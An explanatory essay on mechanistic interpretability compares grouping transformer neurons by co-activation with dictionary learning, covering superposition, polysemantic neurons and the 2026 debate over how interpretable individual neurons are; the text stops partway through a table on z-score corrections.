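# Grouping neurons by co-activation versus dictionary learning for finding the concepts a network uses

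## Neurons, concepts and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Training produces billions of numbers with no labels. To explain how a language model arrives at "apple" rather than "pear" after the word "an", researchers have to work out which of those numbers matter and what they represent.

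If things go well, they stand for concepts. A concept here means a property of the input, or of the intended output, that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in Korean" or "the next word should begin with a vowel". Many papers call this a "feature", and no definition satisfies everyone. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a concept, but this includes mixtures like "cat plus car". The second counts any property that humans understand, but this excludes properties that a protein-folding network might have discovered and chemists haven't. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Elhage and colleagues wrote with the third definition in mind, and admitted that it is slightly circular.

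There are two families of methods for finding the concepts a network uses. One groups neurons that are active, or influential, on the same inputs. The other, dictionary learning, trains a second model to express the network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Which makes more sense depends a lot on what a single neuron represents.

### What a neuron does in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. This vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each block of the network then computes something from it and adds the result back. Attention blocks carry information from one token to another, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately. The residual stream is therefore a running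 sum, and a later block can remove something from it only by adding the negative.

A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP block. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model that interpretability researchers use a lot, has 14,336 of them in every layer. In Llama and most of its contemporaries the neurons are gated, and *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a single one in terms of three weight vectors, all fixed once training ends. Two of them are for reading and one is for writing:

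1. The neuron takes the residual stream vector x, after a normalisation step, and computes its dot product with a gate vector and with a linear input vector. This gives two numbers, g and u.
2. It puts g through a nonlinear function called Swish, which is g / (1 + e^(−g)), and multiplies the result by u. The product h is the neuron's activation.
3. It adds h times its output vector to the residual stream.

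Swish barely changes large positive numbers and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the gate works roughly like a switch. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7. With g = −4 and the same u, it is about −0.14, so the neuron adds almost nothing. If the gate is open and u is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. Older designs have a single reading vector and a simpler nonlinearity, the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

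So a neuron can only move the residual stream along one line, and the input determines how far and in which of the line's two directions.

### Preferred axes

A layer's activations form a vector with one coordinate per neuron. We could describe the same vector using any other set of axes, so we need a reason to treat the neurons' axes as special.

The choice of axes affects what a ReLU layer computes because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, two ReLU neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees before the ReLU, the same point becomes (√2, 0). The ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). Elhage and colleagues call axes of this sort a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes a network somewhat more likely to align its concepts with single neurons, but doesn't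 guarantee it.

Where one measures also matters. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the preferred axes in the activations before the output projection. They expect none in the MLP block's output, because the projection has mixed the neurons' contributions together.

The residual stream shouldn't have preferred axes either, because every block reads from it and writes to it through weight matrices. Rotating the stream and applying matching rotations to all those matrices gives a network that computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* on a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that doesn't depend on the axes, and the loss, a measure of prediction error, barely changed.

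Trained models don't fully fit the argument, because some of their residual coordinates behave differently from the rest. In the same experiments, a typical layer had between 20 and 60 residual coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. If concepts lay along random directions, their effects would be spread evenly over the coordinates and these extremes wouldn't appear. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ruled out normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the extremes to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why Adam is a plausible cause. Rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards doesn't change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does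 change the one Adam produces.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) measured this leftover preference by matching individual coordinates of the hidden states across 12 language models. The average correlation between matched coordinates was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small but probably real, since it had the same sign in every pair of models. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) finds preferred axes in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but not in the residual stream, so the two results differ on whether the residual stream has any preference at all. Neither gives much reason to expect that a single residual coordinate stands for a concept, though that expectation is at least reasonable for MLP neurons.

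### Polysemantic neurons

Some neurons meet that expectation. Others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. This suggests that the neuron isn't detecting a subtle visual property that cats and cars share.

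Language models have such neurons too. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *DUNE* (2026) reports a neuron in Gemma 3 270M, a small model from Google, that responds to both web styling code and conversational prose. In 2026, researchers began to dispute how much of this mixing is real.

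Polysemantic neurons make it harder to trace a computation from neuron to neuron. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them is effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

### Superposition

The best-known proposed explanation for why training produces neurons like this is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) writes this as y = Az, where z is a list of n concept strengths, y is a vector of m activations, and m is smaller than n. Each column of the matrix A is the direction of one concept. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so some of the n directions have to overlap, and reading one concept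 picks up a bit of another. The overlap is called interference.

Olah and colleagues noticed that InceptionV1 has a neuron in one layer that cleanly detects cars, and that the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Elhage and colleagues later first demonstrated it happening in toy networks small enough to understand completely, where it appears during training. Each network compresses a list of concept strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx, and is trained to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). To recover each concept's strength, it takes the dot product of h with that concept's direction, adds a constant, and sets any negative result to zero.

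In a simple example of superposition, three concepts share two dimensions. Concepts A, B and C are arrows of length 1 from the centre of a clock face, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Any two are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is −½.

Suppose only A is active, at strength 1. The stored vector is then the arrow A. Reading it along A gives 1, which is correct. Reading it along B and C gives −½ each, but the ReLU turns both errors into zero, so all three readings are correct even though three concepts share two dimensions. Without the ReLU the errors would remain, and the linear version of the toy model never stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

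If A and B are active together, the stored vector is A + B, an arrow of length 1 pointing at 2 o'clock. Reading it along A gives 1 − ½ = ½, and reading it along B gives the same, so both concepts come out at half strength. If all three concepts are active, the arrows cancel, the stored vector is zero, and none of the concepts can be recovered.

The scheme therefore works well only when the concepts rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then A is alone on about 98% of the inputs where it is active, and the network can recover it exactly. If each is active on half of all inputs, A is alone on only a quarter of the inputs where it is active. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, which is presumably why the classifier can use the same neurons for both.

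The trained toy networks behave as this arithmetic suggests. Each has two dimensions for five concepts of unequal importance. When the concepts are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each concept is absent 80% of the time, the network stores four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stores all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in the pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31. A ReLU alone won't remove this because it is positive, but adding a negative constant b before the ReLU can push it below zero.

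A plane has room for only a few nearly perpendicular directions, but the number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so a network could in principle store a great many concepts with little interference between any two.

Suppose the clock's horizontal and vertical axes are two neurons. A lies on the vertical axis, but B and C each have a component of −½ along it, so the vertical neuron's activation changes with all three concepts. The horizontal neuron's activation rises with B and falls with C, so neither neuron corresponds to a single concept.

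### Polysemanticity without superposition

Researchers can observe that a neuron responds to several things. Superposition is one hypothesis about the cause, but mixed neurons can arise in other ways, so observing them is not enough to show that a network is in superposition.

One reason a neuron can respond to several concepts is that the concepts' directions are not aligned with individual neurons. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). There are enough dimensions for the two directions to be perpendicular, but each neuron still responds to both concepts.

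Bricken and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which a network has a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common concepts, and each concept calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the network predicts that concept's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two concepts, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. They met this problem in practice when they trained models so sparse that superposition was impossible and still found neurons that responded to more than one concept.

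Superposition can also occur in parts of a network that have no neurons, and so no polysemantic neurons, such as the residual stream. The toy models show that superposition can arise, but not that it explains most of what happens in a large language model. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally valid or merely useful.

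If a layer holds more concepts than neurons, sorting the neurons into groups can't give every concept its own neurons. Older statistical tools such as principal component analysis don't help either because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, they can't find more directions than there are dimensions. These limits were the main motivation for dictionary learning.

### What each method returns

Both families of methods can start from the same table. Run the network on many inputs and write down the activation of every neuron on each one, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and ten million prompts, this activation matrix has ten million rows and 14,336 columns. Here is an invented one with four of each:

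| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "She peeled an" | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "17 + 25 =" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| "17 + 25 is not an" | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| "The river runs" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron-grouping method returns lists of columns. In the invented matrix, it would return neurons 1 and 2 as one group (something to do with "an") and neurons 3 and 4 as another (something to do with sums). *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) does this for Llama-3.1-8B. It groups neurons from many layers together, using estimates of each neuron's influence on the predicted token instead of raw activations. One group consists of six neurons, each from a different layer, out of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers. After "an", this group promotes words that begin with a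 vowel. Each list contains only neurons that already exist in the network, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. If neuron 2 also took part in sums, a method that allows each neuron only one group would have to leave it out of either the "an" group or the sums group.

A dictionary method returns two matrices. One lists learned directions, each with a weight for every neuron, and the other records how active each direction is on each input. In sparse dictionaries, these learned units are called latents. Multiplying the two matrices and adding a constant vector approximately reproduces the original table. In the invented example, two latents with directions (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) would nearly reproduce the table. The third row is exactly 4 times one plus 5 times the other, while the first row comes out as 4.5 and 4.5 where the true values are 5 and 4. This error is a drawback,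 but the method allows a neuron to have a weight in any number of latents, and there can be more latents than neurons. In their main analysis, Bricken and colleagues describe 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. They found these with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each row from a few active latents. One can also apply a dictionary to the residual stream, where grouping makes much less sense because the columns themselves are close to arbitrary.

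Grouping columns differs from clustering rows, which sorts inputs by how similarly the network responds to them. In the invented matrix, two groups of neurons produce four different rows: one has "an", one has a sum, one has both and one has neither. Ten concepts that can occur in any combination could produce 1,024 kinds of row. A row cluster is also a set of texts, so it can't be switched off in the network. Finding the neurons responsible for the similarity between prompts still requires going back to the columns.

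## Deciding whether single neurons are a usable starting point

Grouping methods don't split neurons, so if a neuron does two unrelated jobs, any group that contains it includes both. It therefore makes sense to find out first how often neurons do unrelated jobs. In 2023 most interpretability researchers would probably have said that they nearly always do. In the autumn of 2026 several of them published evidence that they rarely do, and others disputed it within weeks.

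### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known early test, described in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), was automated. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-4 some text on which a neuron in the older model GPT-2 fired strongly, and had it write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation scored well if the predictions were close to the real activations. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, according to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Neurons also scored poorly when a human rated them in the one-layer transformer of Bricken and colleagues. The median neuron got 0 out of 14 because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

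A low score of this kind can mean that the neuron has no coherent meaning or that the explainer is bad, and in 2023 it was hard to tell which. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) identifies three other reasons for pessimism in the older literature. Neurons fired on unrelated inputs, and their explanations changed with the dataset. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons at different depths. Facts seemed to be spread over many neurons, so reading one neuron wouldn't reveal much about any one fact. Most of the field moved on to trained dictionaries.

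### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and the OpenAI study. In October 2026, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that he and others had misread the evidence.

*Zoom In* had found nothing in common between the cats and cars that activated a famous neuron in InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both have, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an MIT Technology Review report on his essay. He also retracts the example that gave superposition its name, a circuit in which a car signal spreads over dog neurons. He writes that nothing later in the network reads that combination of dog neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

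Cammarata's retraining experiment is more informative. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with newer architectural components, keeping the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of them were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This counts against the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have been the hardest to interpret. However, Cammarata himself judged which neurons were "easily interpretable", and results from an image classifier may not carry over to a language model.

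For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The audits count the positive and negative activations of each gated neuron as separate poles, because the two signs can mean different things. About 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

The 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 come from different models and tools and measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose activations GPT-4 could predict well from a short explanation, while the 90% is the share that seem to have one main role when a person looks at them. A neuron could easily count toward the 90% but not the 1.7%, for example if it detects references to the Titanic but the explanation doesn't make clear which word it fires on.

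### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts detecting new things, each close to something it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, while someone who had followed its training would know that "diy" links them.

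Superposition instead predicts that knowing one concept a neuron responds to barely helps you predict the others, since the concepts share a neuron merely because they rarely occur together.

A plausible story about how a trained neuron developed through recursive generalization is weak evidence, because a clever person can connect almost any two things by a chain of small steps chosen afterwards. Snapshots from training are better evidence because they can show whether the proposed steps happened in the proposed order. Cammarata followed neurons through training, including the least legible ones he could find in an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture. He reports that they came to respond to new inputs related to the ones they already responded to. His finding would be more convincing if judges had rated how related the inputs were without knowing which ones shared a neuron.

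For grouping, the origin of the mixture matters less than its effect. A neuron that fires on both "iy" and "do it yourself" still responds to two kinds of input, and it might belong with different neurons on each. But the mixture would at least be understandable, and a neuron that seemed out of place in a group would usually turn out to have some connection with the rest.

### What counts as one job

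The 90% also depends on a threshold, as Cammarata explains. Qwen3-32B has a neuron whose strong activations are about the Titanic, but whose weak ones include voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether that counts as one job depends on how many of the weaker activations one includes. It also depends on the tool. An automated check found several unrelated jobs for the same neuron. Inspection showed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word, which the check had missed because it used only the preceding text. The count also depends on judgement calls, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

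In the samples he examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of the mixtures or single jobs looked non-arbitrary, but he says those samples were small. He gives the overall score mainly because early readers wanted a number, and he asks people not to rely on it too heavily.

*Media Monitor* reports that several researchers were unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

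Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's numbers, because one can know what most neurons respond to and still have no idea how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, which grouping methods are supposed to help answer.

### How much depends on the strong activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* a month after the essay. Cammarata is one of the five authors, so the paper isn't an independent check. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A shared expert processes every token.

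In their first experiment, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

This partly settles the threshold problem. Neurons look most mixed when their activations are weak, and if the model hardly depends on those activations, that is a reason to leave them out apart from wanting tidy neurons. However, an average loss can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues also needed what they call double-negative activations to restore the model's reasoning, so strength alone is presumably an imperfect guide to which activations the model depends on.

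The anonymous account inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that the sparsity figures all came from one model, and repeated the experiment in reverse on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token went up about twentyfold. The other families of dense models, meaning models without experts, show the same pattern less strongly:

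| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the 21.5% is far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the gap comes from the shared expert, which they left untouched. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert's neurons, the original rule kept about 18% of the same model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered this to 12%.

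The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert's neurons look selective in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens the expert receives. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective as with the real router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from the sorting. Nobody has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

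These numbers don't measure whether the neurons are interpretable. A model could need 286,000 neurons on each token, and each could still have a clear function. But nobody will read that many one at a time, so I see the rise as a reason to want groups, not as a reason to expect grouping to fail. The count is also for preserving everything the model predicts. A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons, and Arora and colleagues found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

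### Sorting a neuron's firings into modes

Judging whether two texts are about the same thing is partly subjective, so Tigges and colleagues give more weight to what a neuron does in the network than to how similar the texts are. For a given firing, they trace the neuron's subcircuit, meaning the earlier neurons that drove it and the later neurons that used its output. They then cluster the subcircuits and call each cluster a mode, which is roughly a function the neuron performs with a particular set of other neurons. A neuron that fires on both recipes and chemistry papers has one mode if the same other neurons are involved each time, and two if they differ.

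Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Those with more than one mode had only a few. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons are polysemantic even by this standard.

Defining a job in terms of the computation is better than defining it by whether a person thinks the texts are related. This definition still needs a threshold, because the number of clusters depends on the clustering algorithm's settings. It also means that the evidence for simple neurons already relies on knowing which neurons work together.

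### Testing the descriptions

A correct description of a neuron should let a reader predict what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a neuron's description and decides whether the neuron fires in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages where the neuron fires from random text, but that is an easy test. Random text hardly ever mentions Colorado, so a judge could do well with the description "something about American states" even if the neuron fires only on Colorado.

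This problem is worse because strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. It will correctly flag 95 of the 100, but also 4,995 of the other 99,900, so the neuron fires strongly in fewer than 2% of the flagged passages. The actual error rates may differ between the two directions, but a score of 95% on this test doesn't mean that you can predict from the description when the neuron fires. A harder test would use passages that loosely fit the description but don't make the neuron fire.

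The simulation test is harder to pass. It measures how much damage switching off the neuron does, and then how much of that damage simulated activations undo. A model simulates these activations token by token from the neuron's description. They recovered 73% of the restorable damage. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of this could be undone, the simulated activations would undo about 0.006. The test applies only where the neuron's activation is high, so it provides little evidence about the rest of its range.

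The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that a description has captured something that drives the neuron, but not that the description is complete, because a neuron that responds to two different concepts will fire strongly on text written for one of them.

Controls matter here because standard interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, have given plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks that had never learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases. Tigges and colleagues compare neurons with a set of random directions. Using an untrained network would separately check whether the agents' descriptions sound convincing even when the network has learned nothing.

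The choice of text is another weak point. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability mostly for situations nobody anticipated, so success on ordinary documents is not very reassuring. The post suggests testing on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The same worry applies to grouping. A graph built from encyclopedia articles would group two neurons that always fire together in those articles, even though they may fire separately in a jailbreak.

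### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied what a neuron's output vector contributes to the residual stream. They read the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that shows what each vector promotes in the model's output, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". The neuron can look polysemantic because the prompts' topics are unrelated, and an existing automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

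In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is strong evidence against one version of the idea that neurons mix concepts, in which a neuron's output vector is a blend and later layers have to filter out half of it. It doesn't show that 99% of neurons have a single function, because a neuron can fire in many unrelated contexts and still add only one concept each time. A lens that translates vectors into words may well also miss concepts that have no word, such as "we are now inside a nested bracket".

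The John neuron responds to at least two kinds of input but has one effect on the output, so its grouping depends on which of these a method compares. Grouping by input would put it partly with neurons for hacking tools and partly with neurons for the Bible, while grouping by output would put it with other neurons that promote names like John.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This helps when grouping neurons from different layers, which would make little sense if the same vector meant something different at each depth. Their third finding was that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

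*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons picked by their descriptions, outputs and the passages that activate them most strongly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The selected neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So it is possible to get usable information from neurons without training a second model, but a method that can combine them freely still tends to detect more.

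### Linsefors on where superposition happens

All of this leaves a puzzle. The toy models show that superposition is a good way to store many concepts in few dimensions, so why would trained models not use it in their neurons? Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, has an answer. She thinks that something like superposition happens in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are at or near full capacity. (A network with room to spare doesn't need to compress anything.)

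One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the stream has 4,096 dimensions, while the 32 layers have nearly 460,000 MLP neurons in total, so the neurons' output vectors have to overlap.

Her main argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. As a rough estimate, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√4096, or 1/64. If 100 other concepts are active, their overlaps partly cancel, and a neuron that reads one concept gets an error of about √100/64, or 0.16, compared with 1 for a real signal. The neuron can offset this error with a negative constant, as the toy networks do, so that it writes nothing (or almost nothing, with Swish) when its concept is absent.

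Suppose the neurons are in superposition too, and a concept is spread over ten of them, each shared with other concepts. If one of the ten fires because of something else, it writes the absent concept into the residual stream at a tenth of its usual strength. No nonlinearity sits between the neurons and the stream to remove this error. A neuron in the next layer could still filter out an error of a tenth, but this error adds to the usual 0.16 and whatever earlier layers have left behind. The network could use some neurons to correct errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worth it.

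By this argument, superposition in neurons has a drawback. Whether it is too serious depends on how many concepts are active and how many neurons share them, and theory alone doesn't rule superposition out. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a one-layer MLP that computes, for every pair among m concepts, whether both are present. Allowing a small error, it needs only about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 concepts there are 499,500 pairs, and m^(2/3) is 100. The construction works even if the inputs are in superposition. Constants and logarithmic factors could make the actual number of neurons much larger, but a layer can clearly compute more things than it has neurons.

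Mathematicians can construct networks that compute in superposition, but the evidence on whether training finds them is mixed. One toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's advantage to an accidental mixing of the inputs in its noisy residual stream, and the advantage disappears without that mixing. This supports Linsefors. But training can find at least some computation in superposition. In *Computation in superposition two handcrafted models*, a small network learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, partly with the mechanism that the researchers had designed by hand, which relies on superposition, and partly with neurons that don't rely on it.

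Linsefors also cites VPD, a method from Goodfire that breaks a network's weights into components. It found fewer live components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas superposition would suggest more. This evidence depends on VPD's ability to find all the components.

The interference argument makes me doubt that MLP neurons are as heavily superposed as the residual stream, but it doesn't convince me that they aren't superposed at all. Even if she is entirely right, single neurons may still mix concepts, because superposition isn't the only cause of mixing. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds another cause to those already described, which is that a network may not represent a concept as a direction in the first place.

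### When grouping would be hopeless or needless

Grouping neurons would not work if the boundaries between them carried no information about what the network computes. In that case, random directions would do as well as neurons in tests of description and ablation, a typical neuron's strong activations would be split among many unrelated modes, and its output would usually be a blend. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in the image classifier AlexNet, principal components of the activations explain more of the network's function than neurons do and are easier for people to understand. The language-model results from 2026 suggest instead that neurons are a usable starting point, since most neurons had one dominant mode and few blended outputs turned up.

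Tigges and colleagues mention another way single neurons could have failed as a starting point. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, and the meaningful units might instead be clusters of neurons or directions in activation space. Clusters would be ideal for grouping by co-activation, but grouping would fail if the units were directions that give every neuron a small weight.

It usually takes many neurons to change one fact, and Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons for words after "an". Both findings count against the view that grouping is unnecessary because each concept has one neuron and switching it off removes the behaviour. Even with 460,000 good neuron descriptions, somebody would still have to work out which neurons belong to the same computation.

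The evidence suggests changing the table of activations before grouping its columns. A neuron's positive and negative activations can go in separate columns, which doubles the number of columns for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B from 14,336 to 28,672. Weak activations can be set to zero, with a check on how much this raises the loss. A neuron with several modes can have a column for each, so the Colorado neuron could join one group for American states and another for tornadoes.

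## Grouping neurons with co-activation graphs and embeddings

There are two main ways to find neurons that work together. The first links neurons that are often active on the same inputs, then looks for tightly linked groups. The second gives each neuron a position in space, so that neurons with similar behaviour lie close together. Both depend on counting how often neurons are active together, and it is easy to do this in a misleading way.

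### Building the graph

The graph method has six steps:

1. Choose the inputs.
2. Decide which neurons count as active on each input.
3. For every pair of neurons, count the inputs on which both are active.
4. Compare this count with what chance would produce, given how often each neuron is active.
5. Drop the weak links.
6. Divide what remains into groups.

Shilov and colleagues followed these steps for Llama-3.1-8B. Half of their ten million prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text. They added about half a million prompts covering source code, quiz questions, non-English grammar and similar material, to catch behaviours that they expected to depend on few neurons. Unsurprisingly, the groups were sensitive to this mixture, since a corpus without HTML can't reveal which neurons close HTML tags.

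They looked only at the last token of each prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. This keeps the counting simple, but it misses groups whose neurons activate at different tokens. For example, in "2+5=", some neurons might respond to the two numbers as they appear, and others might add them at the equals sign.

The second step needs a rule for which neurons count as active, because a Swish neuron is almost never at exactly zero. Shilov and colleagues scored each neuron by its attribution, which is the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They counted the top five neurons in each layer as active, leaving out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons. Five neurons from each remaining layer gives 150 active neurons and 11,175 pairs per prompt. The rule stops any one layer from dominating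 the graph, but if eight neurons in one layer always acted together, at most five of them would count as active on any prompt.

Earlier graphs came from image classifiers and used other rules. *Summit* (2019) counted how often each neuron was among the most active for a class of images, and drew links according to the neurons' influence on each other. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (Mostafa and Mondal, 2021) counted a neuron as active on an image if its activation exceeded its own average for the image's class. It picked the most active neurons for each class, linked two of them according to the share of the class's images on which both were active, and added up the classes to get the graph. Neurons for the same class often formed a community, but the method partly guarantees this, because two neurons can be linked only if both are among the top neurons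 for the same class.

### Correcting for busy neurons

A neuron that is active all the time coincides with everything, so raw counts mostly show which neurons are busy. The usual correction is to work out how many coincidences two unrelated neurons would have. If there are N inputs, and the neurons are active on fractions p and q of them, the expected number is Npq. The z-score is the distance between the real count and this expectation, measured in standard deviations:

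z = (count − Npq) / √(Npq(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here are two invented pairs of neurons, each observed over a million inputs:

| Share of inputs on which each neuron is active | Expected coincidences | Actual coincidences | Standard deviation | z-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 2% | 200 | 320 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
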